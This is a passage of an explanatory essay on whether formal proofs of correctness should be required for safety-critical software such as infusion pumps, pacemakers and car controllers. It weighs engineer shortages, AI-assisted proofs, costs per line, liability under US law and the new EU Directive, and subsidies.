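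Suppose a nurse enters 100.1. After each digit, the pump multiplies the number on the display by ten and adds the new digit, so 1, 0 and 0 produce 100. The pump doesn't allow fractions in numbers of 100 or more, so it ignores the decimal point without a warning. The final 1 then produces 10 × 100 + 1, or 1,001. This is below the pump's limit of 1,200, so the pump accepts a number ten times too large. If the nurse enters 200.1, the pump computes 2,001, which is over the limit, and displays "HIGH". This is confusing because 200 and 201 are both acceptable.

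The pump also accepted 9.9.1 as 9.91 and cut 10.09 to 10. The researchers found similar faults when they tried similar sequences on another manufacturer's pump.

This code might have passed an ordinary proof of correctness, because its programmers intended numbers above 100 to be whole, and a specification taken from their design would probably have included that rule. The researchers found the danger while attempting a proof because they used their own specification, based on how people make mistakes.

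The same applies to a fault described in *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces* (Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues, 2014), which covers 30 design problems in nine devices from six manufacturers. On some devices, one key press too many at the maximum value changes it to the minimum, and one too many at the minimum changes it to the maximum. A 2014 safety notice reported that users of an insulin pump had accidentally programmed the largest possible dose this way, and that one had suffered severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). The value wraps round as the Therac-25's counter did, but here the designer may well have intended the wrapping.

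These studies show that proof can address some apparent user errors. They don't show how many injuries it would prevent, because the researchers did not measure how often nurses type 100.1.

### The pacemaker challenge

In 2007 Boston Scientific released the specification of an older pacemaker, and researchers adopted it as a shared test problem for formal methods. Its simplest rules concern timing. At a minimum rate of 60 beats a minute, a pacemaker must send a pulse if it senses no heartbeat for 1,000 milliseconds, and must not send one if it senses a heartbeat sooner. Research teams wrote such rules in several formal notations and proved or model-checked that their designs obeyed them. Some also produced code for laboratory boards.

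A pacemaker that follows its timing rules can still keep a patient's heart racing because of how the heart responds. Many pacemakers stimulate the lower chamber of the heart shortly after they sense a beat in the upper one. If the signal travels back up, the pacemaker can mistake it for a new beat and stimulate the heart again, and the cycle can repeat. A team at the University of Pennsylvania captured this loop by model-checking the pacemaker together with a model of the heart.

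This work was still some way from an implantable pacemaker. The models mostly assumed that heartbeats had already been detected, whereas a real pacemaker has to detect them in a noisy electrical signal, for years on one battery. The challenge showed that researchers can specify and check the timing logic, a critical part of a pacemaker, but it provides no evidence about failures in patients.

### Small programs and small companies

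Medical software is often small enough to prove correct. The Therac-25's software ran on a computer with 32K of memory. But its maker could have spread the cost of a proof over only eleven machines, while American hospitals and other health facilities had more than two million infusion pumps in 2006. Much medical software also comes from small firms, and Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official who thought many of them resisted or had never heard of the principles of software engineering. The FDA says on its pump research page that aerospace companies and carmakers adopted rigorous methods first because failures cost them so much.

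Medical software can also outlive the machine it was written for. The Therac-25's software was developed from a program begun in 1972 for a machine that produced only X-rays. A proof could have helped here where testing did not. A proof that the Therac-20 was safe would have had to list that machine's protective circuits as an assumption. Anyone who reused the code on a machine without those circuits, such as the Therac-25, would then have found that the proof no longer applied.

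Changes to a device are a harder problem. In 2010 the FDA warned pump makers that they might need additional risk assessments to get a modified pump cleared for sale, so even a good repair can mean more paperwork. A proof updated to cover the change could make that review easier, but only if the regulator knows how to read it.

Safety also depends on clinicians, who get used to a device's faults. One radiation therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days with the Therac-25, and an operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. A proof that the machine displays a warning after every fault would not show that clinicians still pay attention to the warnings.

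### How much harm proof could prevent

As a very rough estimate, proof would have prevented between 2% and 15% of all medical device recalls. This assumes that software causes between 8% and 23% of recalls, and that proof would have prevented between a quarter and two-thirds of those. The quarter counts only Wallace and Kuhn's calculation errors, while the two-thirds also counts all their logic errors. The true share could lie outside this range, because the estimate combines figures from different decades and the 23% includes battery-related recalls.

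Recalls are also a bad measure of harm. The 383 recalls that Wallace and Kuhn studied involved no serious injuries, while two software errors in the eleven Therac-25s contributed to three deaths. If Leveson is right about requirements, proof would prevent only a small part of the harm caused by software. The keypad studies suggest it would prevent more, at least where the specification allows for human mistakes. Across all devices, proof would probably prevent only a small minority of failures, since so many are mechanical. The share is likely to be higher for infusion pumps and radiation machines, because a single wrong number can kill and their most dangerous actions are easy to specify.

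## Whether there are enough trained engineers

In 2025 Kleppmann estimated that a few hundred people in the world can write correctness proofs like seL4's, though he called this a "wild guess". If he was roughly right, a law that suddenly required such proofs from every maker of cars and medical devices would be impossible to obey, whatever the makers were willing to pay. But some formal methods take much less training than others, and AI agents can now write most of a proof.

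### What the work requires

The mathematics in a proof about a pump is mostly school arithmetic, but finding the right thing to prove is hard. Suppose the pump stores the total delivered so far, which starts at 0, and the remaining allowance, which starts at 5,000. Each minute the program checks that the rate is no more than the allowance, then adds the rate to the total and subtracts it from the allowance. An engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 5,000.

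The obvious invariant, that the total is at most 5,000, is too weak to prove by induction from one pass through the loop to the next. It permits a total of 4,900 with an allowance of 3,000, a state the real pump never reaches. From there the program would accept a rate of 200 and bring the total to 5,100. The engineer has to add that the total and the allowance always sum to 5,000. A rate no greater than the allowance then cannot push the total over the limit, and the sum stays the same because the program adds to the total the same amount it subtracts from the allowance.

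Finding such facts takes practice, and large programs need many of them. Aaron Tomb of Galois says in *Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification* (Muehlhauser 2014) that writing these facts into the code can take longer than writing the program.

A proof assistant adds work of its own. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 blog post by one of the company's researchers, divides the use of the proof assistant Lean into five tasks: working out which concepts and theorems are needed, expressing them in Lean, splitting big theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and finding out why Lean rejected something. The researcher's worst moments came more often from an early decision that blocked a later step, and rarely from a single proof. In one case, the chosen data type made a necessary theorem false, so many definitions and proofs had to change.

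The team also needs someone who knows how to design software that people can prove correct. Klein, who led the seL4 proof, gave an example when Muehlhauser interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Suppose a device has a log that only one component may write to. In an ordinary design, engineers would have to prove that no other component ever overwrites the log, or prove a complicated file system correct. If they put a small filter in front of the file system to refuse other components' requests to write to the log, they need to prove only the filter, provided that the operating system stops those components from bypassing it. Klein thought that software costs much more to verify if it wasn't designed for proof, so a law that covered existing products would require people who can redesign them.

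### How many specialists there are

Kleppmann had no count of trained engineers, but he reasoned that writing these proofs takes "PhD-level training" and a lot of obscure knowledge about the proof assistant. Heiser observed that most successful seL4 products involved the kernel's creators or several graduates of his university, which also suggests that few engineers have the necessary training.

The number of people who know some formal method is certainly larger. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, drew up a list of 230 prominent experts and had to shorten it. The list leaves out less prominent people but covers every kind of formal method, so it doesn't test Kleppmann's guess about one demanding kind.

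If the true number is 300, those specialists could verify about 205,000 lines of code a year at the rate people achieved on seL4's two refinement proofs, about 680 lines per person-year. That is less code than the engine controller of a 2005 Camry contains. With AI agents, at the rate Kaashoek and Zeldovich achieved on the xv6 kernel, they could verify about 3.6 million lines a year, or fourteen such controllers, but a premium car has close to 100 million lines. Both estimates are probably too high for car software, which is harder to verify than a kernel designed for verification, like seL4, or for teaching, like xv6.

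If the law covered only the critical parts, the same people could prove the correctness of about 200 dose-control programs of 1,000 lines each in a year by hand, or about 3,500 with AI. There are therefore too few specialists to require proofs for all software, but their number doesn't rule out requiring proofs for small critical programs.

### What 130 experts blamed

Garavel and colleagues invited 170 of the people on their list to answer 30 questions in June 2020, and 130 did. One question was what prevents wider use of formal methods in industry. Each expert could choose up to 12 answers, and the table shows some of the answers.

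| Obstacle | Share of experts |
| --- | --- |
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers resist new ways of working | 62.3% |
| Managers don't know about the methods | 57.7% |
| Formal methods cost too much for no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

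The organisers chose the survey's respondents because they had played a big role in formal methods, and they may find it easier to blame engineers' training than the methods. Even so, about 38% thought that people could definitely or probably design trustworthy systems without formal methods. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), a survey that also included engineers who write mission-critical software, similarly identified training as a problem. Its respondents rated scalability, skills and education as the most difficult challenges.

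The second answer in the table suggests that training alone would not be enough, because trained engineers would still have poor tools. The experts were split on who would use formal methods in future. About 42% expected many ordinary software engineers to use them, while 44% expected only a small number of skilled experts to do so. Most of the rest expected both, with many engineers using simple automatic tools and a few experts doing the difficult work.

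### What universities teach

Half of the 130 experts surveyed said universities pay too little attention to formal methods, and another 31.5% said the attention was sufficient but scattered. Only nine thought the level of attention was right. Garavel and colleagues add that courses are shrinking at many universities, probably because people consider them too difficult. Respondents also blamed crowded curricula and staff who don't know the subject.

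Universities typically teach formal methods in a separate course with a reputation for difficulty, according to *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide to moving the subject from universities into industry. It recommends teaching the material in ordinary software development courses and keeping advanced courses for students who want to specialise. About 84% of Garavel's experts also wanted both kinds of teaching. Three-quarters thought students should do laboratory exercises with real tools, and none thought tools should be left out.

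*Rooting Formal Methods within Higher Education Curricula for Computer Science* (2020), a white paper by teachers of the subject, also mentions that formal methods seem unimportant to students because they don't see industry using them. Companies, in turn, avoid formal methods partly because they lack trained graduates. A legal requirement might break this cycle by giving students a reason to take the courses.

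### How long Amazon's engineers took to learn

The white paper calls it a myth that basic formal methods require strong mathematics. Amazon's experience is a good test of this because its engineers learned a formal method at work. They used a model checker with TLA+, a language for describing a system's design in basic set theory and logic.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2014) reports that engineers at every level, including beginners, learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. Some studied on evenings and weekends without help. Rath learned TLA+ and used it to describe critical parts of the DynamoDB database in a couple of weeks. He had already tested the system extensively and written informal proofs about it, but the model checker found a bug that could lose data. The shortest sequence of events that exposed the bug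 had 35 steps.

Brooker, who co-wrote the 2014 account, was less encouraging in a later one. He and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once the company tried to spread it beyond the first teams. The first users may have done better because they badly needed the tool. Newcombe and colleagues had noticed that engineers have almost no spare time to learn such things "unless compelled by need".

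Brooker and Desai blame the look of TLA+, which resembles mathematics more than a programming language. Amazon turned to the language P, in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. Amazon's programmers already thought about their systems this way, and teams behind several of its main storage and database products now use P. P also allows model checking, so unfamiliar notation, and perhaps an unfamiliar way of thinking, probably held these engineers back more than difficult mathematics did.

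With both languages, however, the engineers checked models of designs by automatic search and did not have to prove that their code was correct. A pump maker could train its engineers in a few weeks to check a model of its alarm logic, but that training would not enable them to write a proof like seL4's.

Writing proofs is hard to learn. In a 1990 article, Anthony Hall argued that formal methods don't need highly trained mathematicians, because the work is mostly specification and "the mathematics for specification is easy". In Donaldson's experience, specifications are harder to write than Hall claimed, and many methods also require proofs, which can be a major challenge. The computer scientist Nick Benton wrote in 2006 that he had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as when learning Coq, now called Rocq. A researcher at Galois who quotes Benton felt much the same about learning Lean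 almost twenty years later.

These were experienced computer scientists, so a lack of mathematics cannot explain their trouble. The Galois researcher blames poor interfaces and documentation, but also the need to keep many abstractions in mind and spell out tiny steps that a mathematician would skip. Galois makes a similar complaint about formal tools in general, saying that proof experts developed them for other proof experts.

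### Proof as a puzzle game

DARPA's *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification* describes a programme to test whether large numbers of non-experts could verify software faster and more cheaply than specialists. Tomb's team made StormBound, one of the programme's games. The team ran a program many times and recorded the numbers in its memory at certain points. The game displayed these numbers as pictures, players looked for patterns in them, and a verification tool used the patterns as possible invariants.

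For the pump with two stored numbers, the records might list totals of 0, 50 and 100 next to allowances of 5,000, 4,950 and 4,900. A player who noticed that each pair adds up to 5,000 would find the missing invariant without knowing what an invariant is.

By May 2014 thousands of players had described more than 100,000 patterns. Tomb said that most were simple enough for a computer to find, and that players had missed some that a complete proof needed. He hoped a second version of the game would do better. The first version shows that the number of helpers matters less than whether they can find the difficult invariants.

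DARPA later tried to make the tools easier to use instead. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* describes PROVERS, a programme to guide ordinary software engineers through designing software that is easy to prove correct. Its intended users have bachelor's or master's degrees and no training in formal methods, according to the *PROVERS FAQ* (2023).

### Two kinds of shortage

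A shortage of engineers can mean that too few people have the skill to fill all the posts this year, whatever the salary. A government would then have to pay for training and wait. A shortage can also mean that enough people have the skill, or could soon learn it, but employers offer too little to attract them to this work. In that case, a legal requirement would itself make employers offer more.

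For proofs like seL4's, there is some evidence of the first kind. The researcher at Galois said people who do this work well are "vanishingly rare" and their time is very expensive, so few projects are worth the cost. Tomb also said proof assistants require rare expertise. But both worked for a company that sells this expertise, and neither gave figures for vacancies or pay.

Garavel and colleagues write that employers have given other priorities, especially AI, to many engineers with expertise in formal methods. Those engineers still have the skill, so companies could move them back. One expert in the survey saw little impact from formal methods, judging by companies' job offers, software licences and research contracts. Another wrote that more companies were hiring formal methods engineers. These two anonymous comments are weak evidence about the labour market, particularly since they disagree.

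The survey's main result can't settle the matter either, because its list of obstacles had no option about pay. An expert who thought companies offered too little could easily have ticked "engineers lack proper training". The labour costs from the seL4 project are a poor guide to what a carmaker would have to pay now, because they come from a research laboratory and are more than a decade old.

The kind of shortage probably depends on the method. Amazon's experience suggests that a company can train its own engineers in model checking within weeks if it gives them the time, so any shortage there is mostly of the second kind. Learning to write proofs in a proof assistant takes much longer, so for the first few years of a legal requirement the shortage would be mostly of the first kind.

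### A sudden legal requirement

Suppose a law gave makers one year to supply full proofs, and they needed 600 specialists when only 300 existed. Makers would bid up pay until they dropped half the posts or left them empty. The 300 would earn more but would not produce many more proofs. If pay doubled, a proof that had cost $200 a line would cost $400.

The proofs might also go to the wrong products. A large carmaker could outbid a small maker of infusion pumps for engineers, even though the pump's dose check is much easier to specify than most of a car's functions. Some specialists would stop working on cryptography or operating systems, which many products rely on. Regulators would need the same people to review specifications and might not be able to match the carmakers' pay. Makers who could not hire an expert would be tempted to prove only trivial properties.

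A legal requirement would increase the supply of trained engineers, but some would be available sooner than others. Engineers who had moved to AI projects could return within months. Others could learn model checking in weeks. Newcombe and colleagues found that engineers lacked a need for it, which the law would create. Training new graduates would take several years, and training people to doctoral level would take longer. A government could therefore require simpler checks first and full proofs of small critical programs later, setting the later date far enough away for universities to change their courses. Students and employers would have to believe that the government would keep to that date.

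### From writing proofs to reviewing specifications

AI may ease the shortage of engineers faster than training would. Donaldson had never used Lean before 2026, but with AI he quickly completed a sizeable Lean proof. He had worked on formal methods for many years, so his experience shows that AI can help an expert learn a new tool, but it doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

A researcher at Galois had Claude turn an old research paper into Lean definitions and proofs, and wrote almost none of the Lean by hand. The work probably took longer than it would have without AI. Claude sometimes misunderstood a concept, recorded the misunderstanding in comments and later relied on them. Lean accepted the result because the wrong definitions were still consistent. The researcher needed years of experience to spot the errors. AI has since become much better at proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich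 nearly missed a similar mistake in 2026. Their agents' theorem about power failures assumed a brand-new disk.

Companies will therefore need fewer people to write proofs and more to write and review specifications. Reviewers don't need to know how to complete a proof, but they do need logic. Compare two statements about the pump:

- For every order the pump accepts, there is a limit that the order does not exceed.
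- There is a limit of 5,000 units that no order the pump accepts exceeds.

The requirement that every order have some limit its dose does not exceed is true of every pump, including one that accepts a fatal dose, because the limit can be different for each order. Only a requirement that sets one limit for all orders protects the patient. A reviewer who can't see the difference could approve a worthless theorem, even if its proof is correct.

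A reviewer cannot work out from logic alone that children need a lower maximum dose, though. A pump maker would need a pharmacist or nurse who knows which doses are safe, and an engineer who can tell whether the formal statement matches what that person means. Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate specifications into ordinary language for such people, with some risk of losing subtle points. Testing the specification on concrete cases would reduce that risk. A nurse who cannot read Lean can still say whether the pump should accept 700 units a minute for 100 minutes, and the engineer can check whether the specification gives the same answer.

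Donaldson expects AI to leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be effective. He thinks people learn a difficult formalism partly by being lost for a while, and that they will learn less if they ask an AI model whenever they get stuck. If he is right, companies will find it easier to hire people who can produce a proof but harder to hire people who can recognise when a proof rests on a misunderstanding.

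## What employers and buyers will pay for

Companies will hire people to write proofs or review specifications only if they expect the work to pay. Kleppmann gives two reasons why it usually hasn't. For most software, bugs cost less than proof would, and users bear much of the cost of bugs while developers decide what to spend on preventing them. A law requiring proof wastes money if bugs do cost less than proof, but if they cost more and mostly hurt other people, makers will skip proofs that are worth having.

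### When a maker pays and when society gains

Let *C* be the cost of a proof, *H* the expected harm it would prevent over the product's life, and *s* the share of that harm that the maker would bear through compensation, fines and lost sales. Then:

- The maker gains by paying for the proof if *C* < *sH*.
- Society gains if *C* < *H*.

If *C* is between *sH* and *H*, the maker will skip a proof that society would benefit from. The two limits differ by (1 − *s*)*H*, the harm that falls on other people.

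Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 infusion pumps, and each has one chance in 10,000 of killing a patient through a fault that proof would rule out. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, *H* is 5,000 × 1/10,000 × $10 million, or $5 million. If the manufacturer would bear a fifth of the harm, *sH* is $1 million. A proof that costs $4 million would then save society $1 million overall, but the manufacturer would lose $3 million. If the proof cost $500,000, the manufacturer would pay for it even if no law required it.

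If the risk is only one in 100,000, *H* falls to $500,000, and a law requiring the company to buy a $4 million proof would waste $3.5 million. *H* also excludes any harm that cheaper methods would prevent. If better testing removed four-fifths of the original risk, a proof would prevent only $1 million of further harm.

The people responsible for a system may bear very little of the harm when it fails. Bernardi and colleagues describe how London's new ambulance dispatch system failed in 1992, when it kept old records in memory until it ran out of space. The ambulance service wrote off about £1.5 million. Estimates of the deaths from delayed ambulances range from 20 to 30, though it is hard to know how many of those patients would have lived without the delays. Even at £1 million a life, 20 deaths would be a loss of £20 million, more than thirteen times the write-off.

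### Cost per car and cost per pump

A maker pays for a proof once, however many copies of the product it sells. The table shows what it would cost to prove a 10,000-line controller correct at three prices, spread over a million cars or 5,000 pumps.

| Cost per line | Where the price comes from | Whole proof | Per car | Per pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | Roughly what seL4 cost | $4 million | $4.00 | $800 |
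| $127 | The seL4 team's estimate for a similar new kernel | $1.27 million | $1.27 | $254 |
| $12 | xv6, with AI agents | $120,000 | $0.12 | $24 |

In the example above, the expected harm was $1,000 a pump, of which the maker bore $200. Suppose a fault in the car's controller has one chance in a million of killing someone, so that the expected harm is $10 a car and the carmaker bears $2. If proof costs $400 a line, neither company pays for it, although society would gain from both proofs. At $127, only the carmaker pays, and at $12 both do. Cheaper proof can therefore achieve some of what a law would, and it makes the most difference to companies with small sales.

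Even that may not be enough when a product sells very few units. Atomic Energy of Canada installed only eleven Therac-25s. Proving a controller of this size correct would have added about $364,000 to the price of each machine at $400 a line, or about $11,000 at $12 a line.

Makers can also share a proof. If a supplier sold one proved controller to twenty pump makers, the $4 million would come to $40 a pump. Each maker would still have to check that the supplier's specification suits its own pump.

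Costs were falling before AI could write proofs. Heiser reported in 2016 on his blog microkerneldude that his group had designed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is a correct translation. Proving two file system operations correct took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. At the labour cost in the 2014 seL4 paper, that is about $83 a line, or $167 a pump, just under the $200 the maker would pay. But these were small pieces of code, and the group's file systems used about twice as much processor time as ones written by hand in C.

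### Why buyers don't reward correctness

Customers notice a slow product, but they can't see whether its code is correct. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market is affected when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of second-hand cars, where the seller knows which ones are bad ("lemons", in American slang) and the buyer doesn't.

Suppose hospitals would pay $1,000 extra for a pump whose dose check has been proved correct, and the proof costs the maker $800 a pump. Both sides would gain from the sale. But if half the pumps on the market have a proof and hospitals can't tell which, they will pay at most $500 extra for any pump. Makers then lose at least $300 on each proved pump, so they stop paying for proofs. As fewer pumps have proofs, hospitals will pay even less extra, until nobody sells proved pumps.

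A buyer can verify a proof by rerunning the checker, which isn't possible for most hidden qualities. The hospital would still need an expert to read the specification, and a company that had proved only something trivial could also advertise "formally verified" software. Hospitals might learn more from a warranty, such as a promise to pay $10 million if the dose check ever accepts too large an order. That promise would cost little to a maker whose dose check can't make this mistake, but it could ruin other makers.

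Better information would lead buyers to pay more for safety, but still too little, because the people harmed are often not the buyers. A hospital buys an infusion pump, but the patient receives the overdose if it fails. Similarly, a driver chooses a car that may hit a pedestrian.

### Delay and later changes

The prices per line leave out two other costs. One is *D*, the profit a maker loses if the proof delays the product's launch. The other is the cost *R* of repairing the proof after each of *k* later changes. If *F* is the cost of the first proof, then

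*C* = *F* + *D* + *kR*.

At $12 a line, *F* is $120,000 for the pump's controller. If the pump would earn $2 million a year and the proof delays its release by six months, *D* could be as much as $1 million, over eight times the cost of the proof. If the maker updates the software four times a year for ten years and each proof repair takes one person a week, the 40 repairs cost about $107,000 at the seL4 project's labour cost. A single change as disruptive as seL4's reply capabilities would add $139,000. AI agents have made most repairs much cheaper, so for many products the delay may now matter more than the labour. A maker can shorten the delay by starting the proof while engineers are still designing the software.

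Proof may lower the cost of changing software for careful companies, which already pay to test and review each change to unproved software. Engineers on Amazon's S3 storage service used to improve its index, which records where everything is stored, only three or four times a year because they were afraid of breaking it. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that after they wrote a formal specification and used it to rule out one type of bug, they felt able to release improvements every one to two months.

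### Companies that pay without a law

Proof can save a maker money even if the software never hurts anyone. If the maker saves *B* on tests, repairs and recalls, it gains from a proof when *C* < *sH* + *B*. These savings can be large. Bernardi and colleagues quote an industry estimate that finding and fixing bugs takes almost half the money spent on a large system over 25 years.

In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a table built into the chip had missing entries. The mistake was in the hardware, so Intel could not fix it by sending customers an update. It ended up offering everyone a new chip and took a $475 million charge for the recall. The error did little known harm, so almost all the benefit of preventing it would have come from *B*.

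Intel then made formal verification a regular part of designing its arithmetic circuits. For the Core i7 processor, its engineers used it in place of most conventional tests on the part of the chip that executes instructions. They reported in 2009 that this took about 20 person-years. At the seL4 project's labour cost, that is $2.8 million, less than 1% of the 1994 charge. Carmakers, by contrast, now have less reason to prevent bugs, because they can repair most cars with faulty software remotely, which makes each bug cheaper for them.

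Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, pays for verification mainly so that it can keep changing its software. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the program that decides, more than a billion times a second, who may read or change customers' data. After about ten years, its engineers found it hard to convince themselves that a complicated change was safe, even with several rounds of review and outside attempts to break in. They spent four years on a replacement in Dafny, a language built for verification. The replacement has 2,751 lines of program code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof.

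Only a third of the effort went into writing the Dafny code. Another third went into a compiler that turned it into readable Java, and the rest into testing, which included comparing the old and new programs on a quadrillion real requests. Chakarov and colleagues report that the new program is three times as fast as the old one, while AWS puts the gain at 50%. Neither says what the project cost. If it cost $10 million, that would be about 32 cents per billion decisions made in the first year.

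Speed is a large part of what Amazon gets from paying for proofs. Brooker and Desai describe a proof that let engineers use a faster version of RSA encryption, which handled up to 94% more work on one of the company's processors. In 2024 slides, AWS says a verified version of two other cryptographic algorithms took one person-year of work and calls it "Worth it at scale". The company also pays for proof at critical security boundaries. For example, all AWS Graviton5 machines now use a formally verified component to keep customers who share a machine apart.

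Brooker and Desai call the returns on this kind of work "excellent" but give no financial figures, and all these reports come from employees writing about successes. Amazon's reasons also don't apply well to infusion pumps, because a dose check that runs twice as fast saves the maker nothing.

Airbus has paid for proofs partly because they replace tests. Aviation rules require the company to check each small unit of critical code against its requirements, and for some software on the A380 it proved units correct instead of testing them. It also uses automatic tools on larger programs. In 2003 the static analyser Astrée took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer to show that 132,000 lines of the A340's flight-control code could not cause a run-time error. A company that does little testing would save much less by replacing tests with proofs.

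### Liability in the United States

Governments can raise *s* by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the pump example, the maker bore a fifth of the harm and would pay at most $100 a line for a proof. If it bore half the harm, it would pay up to $250 a line. If it bore all the harm, it would pay up to $500, which is the most the proof is worth to society.

People in the United States can sue the maker of a defective car or medical device that injures them, but several things limit how much the maker pays. In many states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so someone has to find the fault. In the Oklahoma case against Toyota, the plaintiffs' experts spent about 18 months on the code. Few people with an injury such as a broken leg could pay for that much work. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval blocks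 most state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Infusion pumps usually go through a lighter review, so more claims against their makers can go ahead.

Businesses that lose money when software fails usually have to rely on their contract with the supplier, and software licences commonly cap what the supplier owes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers around the world. Bernardi and colleagues put the cost at $8 billion.

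Toyota paid a great deal over unintended acceleration, but little of it for faulty code. Its $1.2 billion penalty was for concealing other problems, and it took a charge of about $1.1 billion to settle claims that the scare had reduced the value of owners' cars. A jury awarded $3 million over the throttle software, and Toyota later settled other injury cases on mostly private terms.

At $400 a line, proving the 257,000 lines of the Camry's engine software correct would have cost about $103 million, about the same as 34 such awards. Spread over the roughly 430,000 Camrys of one model year, that is $239 a car. At $12 a line, the proof would cost $3.1 million, or about $7 a car, and one award would nearly cover it. The real cost would have been higher, because Toyota's code was much harder to prove correct than xv6. Liability gave companies far too little reason to pay for proofs written by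 people, but it may give them enough reason to pay for proofs written by AI.

### The European Union's new directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, so pumps already in hospitals stay under the 1985 rules.

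Suppose a nurse means to type 70 and types 700, the pump's 16-bit dose check accepts the order, and the patient is injured. The patient still has to show that the pump was defective and caused the injury, but the Directive makes this easier:

- If the patient has a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
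- The court also presumes a defect if the pump obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.
- The nurse's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient.

The maker can rebut these presumptions, and a machine-checked proof might help it do so. The maker can't exclude its liability by contract. It also can't avoid liability by showing that a later update under its control introduced the fault, or that the pump was safe until the maker stopped supplying updates.

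A maker has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Cheap proof may weaken this defence, since a company could hardly argue that an overflow was undiscoverable if an AI agent could have found it in an afternoon. But courts have yet to rule on that, and countries may restrict the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland will continue to exclude it.

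A proof does not protect the maker from liability if the specification was wrong. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a pump that correctly applies an adult's limit to a child could still be defective. Liability therefore gives the maker a reason to get the specification right, which a law that only required a proof would not do.

The Directive covers only harm to individuals. It excludes damage to equipment used only for work and to data used professionally. If a faulty update shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have no claim under the Directive for its losses, though an injured patient might. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, and some medical devices last longer.

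EU countries also have to pass their own laws to put the Directive into effect, and many are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had finished and twelve had draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the law's practical effect to become clear only with the first court decisions. Where a country misses the deadline, injured people may have to rely on the old rules for a while, because a directive does not normally bind companies until the country writes it into national law.

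### Objections to liability

Companies often object that liability discourages new products. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green politician's reply in a dispute over separate rules for AI: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Safe chargers exist, so the comparison fits less well for a driverless car that still crashes, but less often than human drivers do. Its maker may have to pay for every crash it causes but earns nothing for the crashes it prevents, so strict liability could keep a safer car off the road. One answer is to apply similar rules to human drivers and their insurers, so that the safer choice also costs less.

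A small company can also go bankrupt before it has paid. If the pump maker has $2 million and one death costs $10 million, it can pay for at most a fifth of the harm, however much it legally owes. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged less for pumps whose dose check had been proved correct. The insurers would need experts to read the specifications, as hospitals would. The Directive also lets countries compensate victims of insolvent companies from a separate fund, but such a fund gives companies no reason to be careful.

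Courts also make mistakes. Restarting a Camry erased the evidence of whether a software task had stopped. If the law presumed a defect in such cases, carmakers would sometimes have to pay for crashes caused by drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. Better data recorders would reduce these mistakes. Without such recorders, lawmakers have to choose between leaving some victims uncompensated and making some companies pay for accidents they did not cause.

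A failed proof is a written record of a fault, so a company that tries to prove its pump's dose check correct, fails and sells the pump anyway has created evidence against itself. Some lawyers might advise it not to try. The Directive penalises companies that withhold documents but can't make them produce documents that never existed. This is an argument for requiring proofs as well as imposing liability. If safety rules required a proof and a maker had none, a court applying the Directive would presume that the pump was defective, provided the rule was meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered.

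### Objections to subsidy

A government could instead pay part of the cost. The pump maker in the example would pay up to $1 million for a proof, so at $127 a line it would need a subsidy of $270,000, and society would gain $3.73 million overall. At $400 a line, the subsidy would rise to $3 million and the overall gain would fall to $1 million.

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay a company to avoid hurting its customers. Officials also can't observe how much the company would have spent without a subsidy. At $12 a line, both makers in the example would pay for their own proofs, so any subsidy would pay for work they would do anyway. A company paid for each proof also has a reason to prove whatever is easiest.

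These objections are weaker for work that many companies can use and none can easily charge for. The seL4 project's reusable tools and proof libraries, for example, cost about $1.25 million. No pump maker would have paid for them on its own, because its competitors would have got most of the benefit. The same is true of a model of a common processor or a standard specification for infusion pumps. A government that funded such work could require the recipients to publish it, so that hospitals and outside experts could check it for mistakes.

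## What happened when standards and governments asked for proof

Liability and subsidies leave makers to decide whether to prove their software correct. Some governments have gone further, requiring suppliers to use formal methods or offering a higher grade to those that did. Their experience is the best guide to how a new requirement might work.

### Defence Standard 00-55

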